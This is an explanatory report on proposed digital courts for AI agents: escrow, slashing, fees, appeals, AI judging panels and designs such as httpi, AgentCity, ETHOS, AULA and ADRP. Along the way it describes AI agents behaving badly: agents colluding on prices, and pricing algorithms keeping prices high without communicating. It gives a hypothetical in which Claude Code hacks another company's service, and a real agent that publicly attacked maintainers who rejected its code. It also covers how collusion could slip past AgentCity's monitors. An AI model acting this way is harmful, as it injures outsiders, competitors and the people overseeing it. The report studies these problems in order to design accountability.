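# Digital courts for AI agents: penalties, appeals and the judging of disputed work

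## What a digital court for AI agents is

A digital court for AI agents is a procedure, run largely in software, for handling complaints about AI agents, and it can move money or restrict access as a result. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions such as buying, selling or writing code with little step-by-step human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. These procedures are courts only in a loose sense. Their authority comes from the parties accepting the rules before they trade, much as in private arbitration. Their power is mostly limited to money already deposited and services from which an agent can be excluded.

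Interest in the idea has grown as agents have gained the means to pay. In July, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the launch of a 40-member body to look after x402, a standard that lets agents send and receive payments over the web. Four days earlier, 27 companies had launched Internet Court, an open standard for disputes between agents, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). Most designs are still untested papers, forum posts and draft specifications, and several of their authors have a product to sell.

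### One dispute from start to finish

Suppose a furniture maker tells its AI agent to buy a list of 200 suppliers. The agent finds a data company whose agent offers such a list for $400, and the two agents agree on the deal in minutes. No employee at either company reads the exchange.

Before any money moves, each side needs to know who is behind the other's agent. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield noted in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents casually wreaking economic havoc* (2024) that a new business has to register a name, an address and a person whom others can sue, but an agent can start trading with none of these. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* distinguishes two partial remedies: a scheme that identifies the company operating a bot, and an x402 payment signature, which identifies the user who authorised the payment. But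 the signature proves control of an account, and someone still has to know whose account it is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person without publishing the name. The furniture maker's agent could then confirm from the registry that an accountable company or person is behind the offer, and would learn which one from what the seller's agent presents.

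The agents then write down acceptance criteria, the conditions that the delivered work must meet. Here, the file must list 200 firms, each with an address and a working contact, all up to date. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft specification from the company SwarmSync.AI that is not an internet standard, requires the parties to put such conditions in a form that software can check, or else to mark them as needing review. Code can count 200 rows and confirm that every telephone number has the right number of digits, but it cannot tell from the file alone whether a firm still trades. *RFC*, a request for comment on the forum Ethereum Magicians, proposes that both parties also agree in advance on the exact AI model that will judge the work, the full text of its instructions and the number of times it will run.

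The furniture maker's agent now pays the $400 into escrow, where a third party or a program holds it until the buyer accepts the work or somebody decides a dispute. In many designs the holder is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed rules. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also proposes that the seller deposit a stake before starting, which is money the seller can lose if found at fault. Say the data company deposits $100. Taking part or all of a stake as a penalty is called slashing.

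Some jobs would be settled at delivery. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a computing task in which the hired agent submits a mathematical proof of completion, and the smart contract checks the proof and pays. A supplier list comes with no such proof, but the data company's agent can supply a log. Each signed record in the log carries a digital fingerprint of the record before it, so altering an old entry visibly breaks the chain. The log may establish that the agent consulted a business register on Tuesday and delivered 200 rows on Wednesday. But as Stone points out, evidence that an agent took certain steps doesn't show whether those steps gave the principal what it had asked for.

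Thirty of the 200 entries are out of date because the firms have closed or moved. Under Stone's terms for a deal of this size, the furniture maker has 72 hours to object, and if it doesn't, the program releases the money to the seller. Its agent may raise a flag, but only the principal may file a complaint, and filing costs 10 percent of the deal, or $40. A filer who wins gets the fee back, one who loses after bringing new evidence forfeits half of it, and one whose complaint was frivolous forfeits all of it. Tomašev and colleagues would instead ask the buyer for a bond, which is money posted to bring a claim or an appeal and lost in whole or part if the claim or appeal fails. The bond must match the seller's stake, so the furniture maker would lock up $100.

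Both sides then submit evidence. The furniture maker sends 30 returned emails and disconnected numbers. The data company sends its log, which shows the register still listed all 30 firms as active on the day of delivery. The terms left open whether "up to date" meant accurate according to the register or accurate in fact, so a judge must decide. In this report, a judge is whoever decides the case, whether a human or an AI model. The literature also uses the terms juror, validator, arbitrator and adjudicator. Stone sends disputes over deals of up to $1,000 to a panel of AI judges, who have four hours to rule, and disputes over larger deals to human judges, who have a day.

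The panel can release the payment, refund it or split it. If it splits the money in proportion to the faulty entries, the furniture maker gets back 15 percent of the price, or $60, and the data company gets $340. The smart contract carries out the order at once, and in a design with stakes it can also slash some of the seller's $100. These sums are small enough to make filing a complaint a close decision. If a partial award counts as a win and returns the fee, the furniture maker gains $60 by winning and loses $20 if it fails despite honest new evidence. Filing is worth it financially only if the chance of winning exceeds one in four, even before counting the cost of checking 200 telephone numbers.

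Either side may appeal by asking another panel, usually a larger one, to decide the case again. At the $400 level, Stone allows 12 hours to appeal, enlarges the panel from three judges to five and requires four of them to agree. The escrow is then paid out, so if the furniture maker finds another 20 dead entries a month later, there would be nothing left to refund. Tomašev and colleagues would still let the finding lower the seller's reputation score.

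The data company's agent may have bought the 30 stale entries from somebody else's agent, and the furniture maker has no contract with that supplier. In the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, liability follows the contracts. The furniture maker claims against the data company, which cannot excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor and has to bring its own claim against the supplier.

### Three kinds of misconduct

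The stale list is an example of poor work, and a similar dispute arises when work never arrives. In both cases the obvious complainant is the buyer, who has paid, can inspect what was delivered, and knows there is money to claim. Sellers have grievances too, since a client can falsely report a failure. Tomašev and colleagues list such reports among the threats to these markets, as a way to ruin a competitor's reputation.

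An agent can do its job well and still harm someone outside the deal. Suppose the data company's agent compiled a flawless list, but sent so many requests to a trade association's website that the site went down. The furniture maker is satisfied, but the association has reason to complain. It has no contract with anyone involved and no money in escrow, so its complaint rests on a general rule (do not disable other people's websites) rather than on acceptance criteria. DiResta's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* opens with a real incident in which an agent under the name MJ Rathbun published an aggrieved blog post after matplotlib, a popular charting project, rejected its code. Volunteers on such a project have signed no agreement, and they must first find out who is responsible for the agent. A court can help outsiders only if the agent's owner accepted the general rules, and preferably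 posted a deposit, before the harm occurred. Even then, if the harm is spread across thousands of people, each person's share may be too small for anyone to file a case.

Secret coordination is harder to bring before a court. Coordination means agents acting together, and it becomes collusion when it harms others or breaks a rule. Suppose five agents that sell supplier lists all agree to charge $400, when competition would push the price to $250. The furniture maker receives 200 correct entries, pays the going rate and sees nothing to object to, because it doesn't know the price would otherwise have been lower. The five sellers profit, so they have no motive to report the collusion. A sixth seller whom the others shut out could still complain, as could a member of the group that falls out with the rest, but a court that relies on complaints may never learn of the collusion.

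The logs may not contain an incriminating message either. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by observing the market, without communicating. The paper proposes searching transaction records for odd patterns, such as money that travels in a circle or prices that move together among supposedly independent sellers. Someone other than a victim has to be paid to do this, and a procedure built around the $400 dispute does not provide for that.

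### Three targets of a penalty

The agent's deposit is the easiest thing to take, because the program already holds the money and nobody has to trace an owner or obtain an order from a public court. *Distributional AGI Safety* would require an agent to post a bond before accepting high-consequence tasks. The bond would go to the harmed party or to an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. The penalty cannot exceed the deposit, so an agent that has deposited $100 and does $10,000 of damage loses only $100. It is also unclear whether losing money matters to the software. *httpi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it does not have to, because an agent with less money can buy less computing power and so does less. That holds only if the owner does not top up the account.

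A penalty on the principal can exceed the agent's deposit and can fall on someone able to switch the agent off or replace it. The scheme in *httpi* extends punishment to the owner's other businesses, so that nobody escapes by founding a new company. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes, however, that few legal regimes hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and that a principal is ordinarily liable only for acts within its agent's authority. An instruction as broad as "go make $1 million" makes both limits hard to apply. The paper also discusses an alternative, which is to treat the agent somewhat like a corporation, with assets in its own name that a court can seize. Those assets would in effect be a deposit.

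Some courts also penalise their own judges. In a token court, judges stake a crypto token and gain or lose depending on how they vote. In *httpi*, AI judges bet on what a human judge would decide and lose money when they are wrong. These penalties are meant to deter careless or bought votes, not to compensate victims. But a court can punish a bad vote only by comparing it with something else, usually the majority vote or a later ruling, and a judge who disagrees with the majority may be right. Writers use "slashing" for both the seller's lost deposit and the judge's, but a proposal that deters misconduct by one may do little to deter it by the other.

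### Why proposers look beyond ordinary courts

The usual argument for digital courts is speed. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* notes that electronic signatures, click-through agreements and platform identity checks are all built for people acting at human speed. Albert Castellana, who runs GenLayer Labs, expects agents to get into disputes faster than any court could handle them, according to Unchained's *How GenLayer Is Building a Court System for Disputes Between AI Agents*. His company sells an alternative, which he describes on the GenLayer site as a court that "doesn't sleep, that's super cheap, and that's super fast".

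The argument from small sums applies with or without AI agents. Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Probabilistic Dispute Resolution, and the Small-Claims Wasteland*, notes that an hour of a lawyer's time can cost more than the claim is worth and that small claims court is rarely worth the effort, so nobody will litigate over $60. Hadfield adds that having to trace the human behind an agent makes enforcement more expensive, and that people enforce rules less often when doing so is expensive.

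Disputes are even harder to settle when the furniture maker, the data company and the judges are in three different countries. GenLayer proposes a "global synthetic jurisdiction". Stone is more cautious and limits his first version to dealings between businesses in the United States, postponing cross-border cases, which suggests that software does not remove the problem of whose law applies. The company that deployed an agent can be sued, which weakens the argument in *The Agent Economy* that code must serve as judge because agents themselves cannot be.

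### Two ancestors

Online dispute resolution began in the late 1990s, when online marketplaces brought together strangers who would never meet in court. SquareTrade, founded in 1999, handled disputes between buyers and sellers on eBay. A complainant filled in a web form that classified the problem and offered common solutions. The other side chose from the same list, and if their choices differed, software guided them through a negotiation. More than 80 percent of disputes ended without a mediator, who cost $29.95 in the remaining cases. The system worked partly because the complaints were so alike: late parcels, bad descriptions and unfair feedback. A parallel procedure for internet domain names added enforcement. If a panel finds that somebody registered a trademark holder's name in bad faith, it can have the name transferred or cancelled without a judge's order. Designs for agent courts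 borrow the standard forms and short deadlines of these systems, and their practice of controlling the disputed asset from the outset.

Slashing comes from blockchains. On a proof-of-stake network, such as Ethereum since 2022, the operators who check and add transactions (validators) lock up tokens for the right to do so. On early proof-of-stake networks, adding a block took almost no resources, so a validator could endorse several conflicting versions of the ledger and collect a reward whichever one prevailed. Networks responded by confiscating part of the deposit of anyone who signed conflicting versions. This offence is unusually well suited to automatic punishment because two contradictory signatures prove it without any interpretation. Thirty stale entries in a supplier list offer no comparable proof, so designers who apply slashing to paid work have to add judges. Kleros, an existing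 token court, has jurors stake tokens on their votes. Kyriakides, Manolova and Zacharopoulos, in *Decentralised Justice*, treat Kleros as a form of online dispute resolution.

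## Proposals for courts that punish rule-breaking agents

Four designs published between December 2024 and November 2026 would make someone responsible for every agent, whether it harms a customer or an outsider such as the trade association whose website went down. They differ on who should judge and how to punish a guilty party.

The earliest proposal is ETHOS (Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System), from *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* by Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024). It would keep a global register of agents on a blockchain and sort them by risk. It would ban mass-surveillance agents, require strict audits of agents that diagnose patients, and let personal assistants certify themselves.

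AgentCity comes from the NetX Foundation, which is developing a blockchain with its own token. It addresses the risk that agents from different owners could plan, carry out and assess a job among themselves, leaving no human able to see which rules they followed. In March, Ruan (2026) proposed splitting up these powers in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, and in April Ruan and Zhang (2026) gave a more detailed design in *AgentCity*. Agents would write the rules for each job as smart contracts, ordinary software would execute them, and humans would judge breaches. The agents could vote on budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds, but humans would set the minimum stakes and the formula for an agent's reputation so that agents could not loosen the standards that apply to them.

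The *httpi* post of September 2026 takes its name from https, the protocol browsers use to check who runs a website and to keep outsiders from reading the traffic. Under httpi, the visitor would also have to prove its identity. Many websites already require a login, but each has its own, so a ban from one site does not apply on others.

The newest design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), appeared in November 2026 in *Law at the Speed of AI* and is the least like a court. It attaches machine-readable contracts and policies to each registered agent, blocks acts that break them, and leaves most questions of liability to ordinary judges.

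### Finding somebody to punish

httpi would recognise only humans and businesses, and it treats a business as a list of its shareholders, weighted by what they own. An agent running on someone's own computer would use that person's identity, and an agent on a company's server would use the company's. Nobody would have to publish a name, because cryptography already lets people prove a single fact, such as being human or having paid a deposit, without revealing anything else. Each human would receive a free rate limit, which caps the requests they can send across all services. A business would have to pay a deposit first, and anyone could deposit more to raise their limit.

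The author expects that some people will sell their identities and that thieves will steal others. The cap limits what each identity is worth, and anyone who proves they hold somebody else's secret key would receive a small reward, so that leaks are discovered quickly. The reward would do less to stop willing sellers, because a buyer who wants to keep using a rented identity has no reason to report it. Someone who rents a thousand identities would also get a thousand free allowances.

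In AgentCity, each agent, tool and sub-agent inherits the owner of whatever created it, and the blockchain records this. If the furniture maker's buying agent creates five helpers to check telephone numbers, a penalty on any of them reaches the furniture maker. Tracing ownership depends on the Registrar, an official agent that confirms who owns each new agent. Ruan and Zhang assume that the Registrar and three other official agents are trustworthy, and they leave to later work what happens if someone compromises one of them.

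AULA has a similar chain but also bars a helper from holding more authority than the agent that delegated the task. An agent with a $400 spending limit could not create a helper with a $500 limit. The helper's acts stay attached to the owner even after the helper ceases to exist, so an owner cannot escape responsibility by creating an agent for one harmful task and then deleting it.

ETHOS would give each agent a digital identity that holds its certificates and audit results. Chaffer and colleagues also raise the possibility of making very autonomous agents legal entities, which would shift liability away from their developers and operators. They offer this for debate but do not recommend adopting it now. For now, developers and operators would remain the first to be held liable.

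### Complaints, alarms and evidence

Under httpi, anyone whose logs show a breach could file a case. The trade association's server would hold a record of each request, signed by the sender, and the association would submit that record to the court. The association would have to act fast, since both sides keep their logs for only a few days. The accused would receive notice and time to send their own evidence.

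The association would not need a contract because everyone who uses httpi accepts the same short set of plain-English rules. The post's example of a first rule is "do not cause human pain". A rule this broad can protect strangers, but the judges must decide whether a website outage counts as pain.

In another of the post's examples, a user gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a harmless instruction, and the agent hacks another company's service from the user's computer. The company brings its case against the user because the agent's calls to the service carried the user's identity. The user then submits a log of the instructions, and the penalty moves to Claude. This protects users who kept good records and can show that their request was harmless. Users who gave vague instructions would have a harder time, and being able to give vague instructions is a large part of an agent's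 appeal.

In AgentCity, software called the Guardian compares each agent's behaviour with its past behaviour and freezes the agent if the difference is too large, even if no one has complained. In an invented example from Ruan, an agent that checks payments against sanctions lists suddenly clears 94 percent of a group of payments, when its usual rate is 89.2 percent. The Guardian freezes that part of its work within 11 seconds. An investigation traces the change to a corrupted data feed, so the agent keeps its deposit. If an agent had cheated since its first day, the Guardian would have no honest period to compare against.

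A second alarm is meant to catch agents that vote together. When agents rank competing proposals for how to divide a job, software compares their rankings and flags pairs that are too similar. If the flagged group could swing the result, the system delays the vote. This addresses one form of secret coordination, but the five sellers who all charge $400 for a supplier list could vote differently and still keep their prices up. Ruan and Zhang also acknowledge that small groups, or groups that coordinate only on important votes, may never trigger the alarm. The third channel is human reviewers, who can read the agents' logs.

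An agent in AgentCity has to submit a digital fingerprint of its log before anyone assesses its work, so it cannot falsify the log once a dispute starts. ETHOS would go further and store the inputs, reasoning and result of every decision on a blockchain. Stakeholders could file public disputes and cite this record. Chaffer and colleagues imagine an agent that distributes disaster relief and favours large cities because small communities are expensive to reach. The record would show what the agent did, but the dispute is about whether its priorities were fair.

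AULA produces evidence at each transaction between two registered companies. Each side's software signs a statement of which version of their contract it applied and what it decided, and an automatic check compares the two statements. If they conflict, or one is still missing after a grace period, the discrepancy goes on record against both owners, and their contract determines what happens next. The parties can also require several approvals for acts they consider especially risky. None of this covers the trade association, but it could at least use the registry to find a company to sue.

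### Who decides

In httpi, several AI judges would bet on each case, and the answer they rated most likely would usually become the verdict. Human judges would decide a random share of cases, with a larger share for serious ones, as a check on the AI judges. If the logs revealed a real crime, the court would disclose the identities of those involved and leave them to their own country's law.

The AI judges would see both parties' reputations along with the evidence. That might help when the logs are ambiguous, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage against established companies. If losing a case damages a party's reputation, a wrong verdict also does more harm, because it would make another wrong verdict against that party more likely.

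AgentCity gives the final say to humans on an Override Panel. The panel can freeze or unfreeze agents, order penalties and amend the system's constitution. It needs at least five members, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Members must stay out of cases that involve their own agents. A two-thirds majority can take the deposit of a member who abuses the position, and the deposit is meant to be large enough to make bribery unprofitable.

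The power to amend the constitution fits poorly with the design's separation of powers, because the people who decide whether an agent broke the rules can also change the rules, including the minimum stakes and the thresholds for freezing an agent. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the system has no defence left if the panel is compromised and most of the agents are hostile.

ETHOS selects verifiers for their reputation, and they check whether claims about an agent match the record. After they finish and the "resolution process" is complete, a smart contract carries out the decision. Chaffer and colleagues say little about that process. They mention special tribunals and votes that give more weight to experts, but they do not say which would rule on the relief agent's priorities.

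In AULA, software checks each act against the agent's contracts and refuses those that break them, so many decisions happen before there is anything to dispute. Some questions go to the operator that keeps the agent's records, and two companies can name in their contract the operator that will settle questions between them. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that such an operator should owe a duty of impartiality. Claims for damage would still go to a public court, with the signed records as evidence.

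### An invented dispute over €340,000

Ruan follows one complaint through AgentCity's institutions. The companies, agents and ruling are invented. On 11 March 2026, the company GSC uses AI agents to process €47.3 million in cross-border payments. The agents send 841 payments and hold back six, including a €340,000 payment to a commodity trader in Brazil that a compliance agent stopped because of an unfavourable news report from March 2023.

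Three days later, the trader's lawyers complain to GSC that the report is out of date and that their client has since resolved the matter. GSC's compliance team then opens a case with the network's court, the Judicial DAO (a decentralised autonomous organisation, which makes decisions through votes recorded on a blockchain). The trader therefore relies on the company it is complaining about to start the proceedings.

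A three-person panel has 72 hours to decide. Its members are a GSC compliance officer, a neutral examiner appointed by the NetX organisation, and a specialist authorised by Singapore's financial regulator. On the second day, the court retrieves the agent's log, which shows that the agent found the 2023 report and applied GSC's rule. That rule was to hold any payment to a company with bad press in the previous 36 months, even if the company had since put things right.

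On the third day, the panel votes 3–0 to release the money. It finds that the agent made no error and recommends an exception for problems that a company has resolved. GSC adopts the exception after a 48-hour review and several automated checks, and the ruling goes into a searchable register of precedents.

Nobody loses a deposit, and the panel awards the trader nothing for the delay. The procedure usefully corrects a bad rule, but the example does not show how the court would punish an agent for wrongdoing. It also does not test how the court handles disputed facts, because both sides accept the log.

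Some of the details are also inconsistent. The case dates the report only to March 2023, and the panel accepts the agent's claim that it was recent enough. But the rule's 36-month window, counted back from 11 March 2026, begins on 11 March 2023, so a report from the first ten days of that month would have been too old. GSC sets aside €195,720 for all six held payments, which is less than the disputed payment alone. The panel also would not satisfy the rules that Ruan and Zhang published a month later, because it has three members when the minimum is five, and one of them works for the company whose agent is under review.

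### What the guilty party loses

httpi could take an owner's deposit or lower the owner's rate limit, and the penalty would carry over to the owner's other businesses. A rate limit of zero would cut the owner's agents off from every service that uses httpi. At first that might be very few. The author expects malicious agents to attack the services without httpi, until those services join for their own protection. A service that joins early, however, would also turn away every honest customer who has not yet registered.

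In AgentCity, an agent that breaks the rules can lose its stake, have its reputation lowered and be frozen. A freeze can cover all of an owner's agents at once. Reputation directly affects pay. For a job that pays $400 after fees, an agent with the lowest possible reputation would receive $300 and one with the highest $500. An owner willing to absorb the losses can still continue the misconduct until somebody detects it.

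Seized stakes go into a common treasury, which helps pay for governance, insurance and transaction costs. Under the default settings, Ruan and Zhang expect the treasury to take in $51,000 a month and spend $98,700, and humans would have to adjust the settings to close the gap. Keeping confiscated stakes gives a system that is short of money an incentive to confiscate more, which puts anyone falsely accused at risk.

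ETHOS offers the longest list of remedies. A smart contract could make an agent's operator pay compensation or a fine, restrict the agent's access to data, or require changes to its programming. The agent could also lose the certificates it needs for further deployment. Chaffer and colleagues would make insurance compulsory for moderate- and high-risk agents. Insurance could help a victim whose losses far exceed any deposit, and safer agents would pay lower premiums.

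AULA's main sanction is revocation, in which an owner withdraws an agent's authority and thereby ends the authority of every helper below it. The two companies can also agree in advance on the damages for a breach. *Law at the Speed of AI* also considers a graded penalty, though only as a candidate for testing in simulations. Everyone who deals with a misbehaving agent would narrow what they allow it to do, in proportion to the breach, and would restore its standing once its owner had put things right.

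The idea comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the BaMbuti, a hunting people in central Africa. A hunter named Cephu secretly placed his net in front of everyone else's to catch the game first. The others took back the meat, laughed at him and refused to speak to him for several hours, but that night he joined in their singing and was one of them again. Agents would not need a central court to enforce such a penalty, but competitors would have a reason to make false reports. The proposed simulations would measure how often agents lie or collude to get another agent punished.

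| | httpi | AgentCity | ETHOS | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case | Anyone with logs of a breach | Monitoring software or human reviewers | Any stakeholder | Automatic checks between contract partners; others can sue |
| Evidence | Signed logs from both sides | Logs with a fingerprint fixed in advance; voting records | Blockchain record of every decision | Signed statements from both sides' software |
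| Who judges | AI models, and sometimes humans | A panel of at least five humans | Verifiers check the facts; the final judge is unclear | Record-keeping operators; public courts |
| Penalty | Lost deposit, lower rate limit | Lost stake, lower reputation, frozen agents | Fines, compensation, restrictions, lost certificates | Revoked authority, agreed damages |
| Who bears it | The owner, including other businesses | The agent's human owner | Developers and operators first, backed by insurance | The registered person or company |
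| What exists | Some outside components | Small pilot with mock contracts | Concept only | Two protocols described as published |

### The argument over httpi

Readers of *httpi* criticized both its premise and its practicality. The post assumes that society keeps people in check by taking money or freedom from those who misbehave. One objection was that only a tiny fraction of human misconduct is visibly punished, and that the world has survived because individual people mostly lacked the power to destroy it. On this view, copying the human system would offer little protection against AI systems that do have that power.

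The author replied that more powerful agents should face identity checks and logging in more or all of their interactions. That would make it easier to identify who caused a disaster. But a court that acts afterwards cannot undo irreversible harm, and the threat of a penalty deters only owners who expect to be around to pay it.

A second objection was that the post assumes all the difficult parts are solved, with reliable identity and perfect judging at no cost, and punishment without side effects. The critic also asked which person, agency or AI would carry out each step.

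The author answered that the pieces already exist. The identity tool zkPassport is in use, for example in a token sale by the crypto project Aztec. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has described the method for judging cases, and Kleros and others are implementing courts of this general kind. The system would not depend on people wanting to identify themselves, because services would refuse anyone who did not do so.

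This is a reasonable start on identity, although a check at a single token sale is much easier than one that every website shares. On judging, Kleros shows that people can build such courts, but not that the courts reach correct decisions. The reply did not address side effects. If a court punishes a shareholder's other businesses, their employees and customers suffer too, and a small shareholder may have had no say in how the guilty company used its agents.

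### What exists as code

In all four designs, identity and record-keeping are more developed than the hearing. httpi has no software of its own, and its author says the details matter less than the general idea of giving misbehaving agents less computing power.

Ruan and Zhang report a pilot with five agents and mock contracts written in Python. Their full experiment, which was still running when they published, uses fixed decision rules in place of the human panel. Ruan builds on an existing NetX blockchain but describes the Judicial DAO as a concept. The remaining work includes deciding who may file a case and at what fee, how to select jurors, when jurors should lose their stakes, and on what grounds a party may appeal.

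ETHOS is also still a concept. Chaffer and colleagues warn that some of its many parts may be incompatible, and suggest piloting it in a single industry, such as finance.

*Law at the Speed of AI* says that two open-source protocols have been published, one for registering agents and data and the other for proving an agent's authority to a stranger. It leaves the procedures for remedies, precedent and the reinstatement of punished agents to a later paper and lists a threat model and empirical testing among its open questions. It invites interested governments and companies to confidential commercial discussions.

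## Protocols for disputes over paid agent work

Under httpi, the trade association whose website went down could bring a case against a stranger's agent. The protocols that companies have written for paid agent work would not allow this, because they cover only buyers and sellers who accepted the rules before trading. Some of these narrower protocols set exact fees, deadlines and panel sizes, so a reader can work out what a complaint costs and whom the rules favour.

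The most detailed protocol is the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP), the source of several terms in the furniture maker's complaint about its supplier list. Stone published the first version on 25 April 2026 and a second on 4 September, which expires on 8 March 2027. Both are Internet-Drafts, working papers that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF's records list Stone's text as an individual draft and show no sign that any group there has adopted it. Stone intended the April version to become a standard but requested only "informational" status for the September version.

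### Disputes for code and disputes for judges

ADRP separates disputes that code can settle from disputes that need judgement. Code is supposed to handle altered logs, agents with expired authorisation, timestamps in an impossible order, and outside data that contradicts the log. Judges handle late work, work that misses the acceptance criteria, missing or ambiguous criteria, and work that meets every criterion but is no use to the buyer. The complainant chooses the category, and software must check that the evidence fits it. Otherwise, a buyer unhappy with the quality of the work could bypass the judges by filing the complaint as a log fault.

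The offence of exceeding instructions, which the draft calls "mandate_scope", is harder to classify. In April, Stone assigned it to code in one table and to judges in another. The September version drops the second table and leaves it to code alone. Code can check whether an agent broke an instruction such as "spend no more than $400", but it cannot tell whether an agent told to find reputable suppliers went too far.

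The software in the draft also does less than the plan calls for. Stone says that a function called verify_resolution needs no arbitrator to settle the disputes meant for code. But the published function checks that an authorised arbitrator has signed a ruling and then converts that ruling into a payment order, so a case without a signed ruling would fail the check.

Disputes about quality depend heavily on the acceptance criteria the buyer wrote beforehand. These can include a text pattern, a required data format, a small program to run on the delivered file, or a note that the work needs review. If the work passes every automatic check, the dispute is supposed to resolve automatically. Suppose the furniture maker's only criterion was that the file contain 200 rows. A list of 200 invented companies would pass, and it is unclear whether the furniture maker's complaint would still reach a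 judge, even though the draft has a category for work that complies formally but is unfit for its purpose. The furniture maker would be safer adding the note, which the draft calls "human_review_required". Despite the name, a $400 job with this note goes to a panel of AI models, assisted by a "curated checker" whose role the draft does not define.

Perhaps few buyers will write criteria good enough for this to work. Stone credits the design to a brainstorming session with a "9-agent panel". Two of its members, EpistemicAuditor and Archaeologist, put the chance that a typical job will have sufficient criteria at 25 percent and 35 to 45 percent, respectively. These are guesses, but Stone takes them seriously enough to require a tool that turns plain English into automatic checks, and a 90-day trial before release. The April version also allows release only if at least 60 percent of disputes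 settle automatically, no more than 2 percent of filings are frivolous, and judges miss no more than 5 percent of their deadlines.

### Who may complain, and by when

ADRP lets agents flag problems but not file complaints, in line with the usual legal view that software carries out a deal for someone else and is not a party to it. The rule also slows the process, because a company whose agents make thousands of purchases would need people to read the flags. On a job like the supplier list, a flag can no longer support a complaint if nobody acts on it within 72 hours.

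The principal can appoint a delegate to file on its behalf. Stone gives a part-time general counsel and a compliance team as examples, but the draft does not require the delegate to be human, so a company could give the job back to software.

The time limits depend on the type of deal. Deals in which payment and delivery happen at the same instant have no objection period. For deals like the $400 list, the escrow program may hold the money for up to seven days. Deals above $1,000 allow 14 days to object, 48 hours to appeal and an escrow period of up to 21 days. The draft does not specify how long both sides have to submit evidence.

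Each case allows one appeal. Appealing counts as filing, so only the principal or its delegate can appeal. On a $400 job, a ruling issued at 8 p.m. on Friday becomes final at 8 a.m. on Saturday, possibly before anyone at the losing company has read it. The five appeal judges come from a different part of the pool. Four of them must agree, and Stone doesn't specify which result stands if they split three to two.

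Under the April rules, the buyer automatically received a refund if the judges missed their four-hour deadline. This gave a dishonest buyer a reason to file a complaint and flood the judges with traffic until time ran out. The September text recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing a replacement panel, and it requires each principal to choose a default in advance. But its table of time limits still lists a refund to the buyer, and it has no rule for cases in which the buyer's chosen default is a refund and the seller's is payment.

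### What a complaint costs under ADRP

On the $400 job, an appeal costs one and a half times the $40 filing fee, or $60. The losing party pays the judges 2 percent of the job's price, or $8.

Suppose a buyer wants a full refund of $400 and will lose the whole $40 filing fee if the judges reject the claim. Ignoring the judges' pay and the buyer's own time, filing is worth it if the chance of winning times $400 exceeds the chance of losing times $40. This is true when the chance of winning is above 40/440, or about 9 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other prices.

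| Price of the job | Filing fee | Chance of a full refund above which filing pays | Total pay for the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1 | 17% | $0.50 |
| $400 | $40 | 9% | $8 |
| $2,000 | $200 | 9% | $40 |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | 1% | $2,000 |

The filing fee has a minimum of $1, a fifth of the price of a $5 job, and a maximum of $1,000, which makes it very cheap to contest a large deal. For the $400 job, the fee would do little to discourage a buyer who received good work and wants it for free. If judges wrongly refunded such buyers one time in ten, a buyer who always complained would on average gain $40 in refunds and lose $36 in fees per complaint.

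An honest buyer with a small complaint does worse. In the draft's example, a buyer who gets 70 percent of the money back still forfeits half the filing fee because the claim did not fully succeed. In the supplier list dispute, the 30 stale entries were worth $60, so the furniture maker would keep $40 after losing half its fee. It would lose $20 if it failed despite honest new evidence, so filing would pay only if its chance of winning exceeded one in three, or one in four if a partial award returned the whole fee. With ten stale entries, the $20 award would only cover the lost half of the fee. Appealing the original $60 award would cost the seller $60, so if it stood to lose that whole fee, it would need a better than even chance of success.

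Stone would also limit each company's complaints to 0.5 percent of its deals over the previous 30 days. This stops a large buyer from complaining about everything. But it allows only one complaint for every 200 deals, so a furniture maker whose agent makes 20 purchases a month would not have enough deals to file one. The trial plan also treats a filing rate above 5 percent as a sign that the fee is too low, but the rate could never get that high if the limit worked.

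In ADRP, "slashing" means that a losing buyer forfeits half or all of its filing fee. A seller at fault cannot be slashed because it posts no stake. A seller that delivers 200 invented companies and loses the dispute gives up a payment it had not yet received, and possibly the $8 for the judges. Its recorded reputation would also fall, but reputation has no effect in the first version.

The $8 is supposed to come from the losing party's escrow, but the only money in escrow is the buyer's $400. If the buyer wins a full refund, the seller has no money in escrow to cover the $8. If the seller wins, taking the $8 from escrow would leave the seller with less than the agreed price.

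Human judges would also earn little. In a dispute over $2,000, five of them would share $40, or $8 each, for reviewing up to 20 files of evidence. Forfeited fees may add to the judges' funds, which would give them a financial reason to call complaints frivolous. SwarmSync would choose the list of judges, although a random draw would select the panel for each case.

The example with the 70 percent refund also shows how ADRP can penalise the wrong party. A small business tells its agent to book a hotel in Portland for $250, and the agent books one in Maine when the business meant Oregon. The judges find that the instruction was ambiguous and award $175 to the business and $75 to the hotel's side. But the hotel provided the booking it was asked for, and the mistake came from the business's instruction and its own agent. The ruling does not penalise whoever built or operated that agent.

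### GenLayer's panels of AI models

GenLayer uses the validators of its own blockchain as judges, instead of a company's list. Each validator stakes tokens and runs an AI model. GenLayer relies on the models being different, so that no single model or operator decides a case. To justify this, it cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which supports larger groups only if their members are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently.

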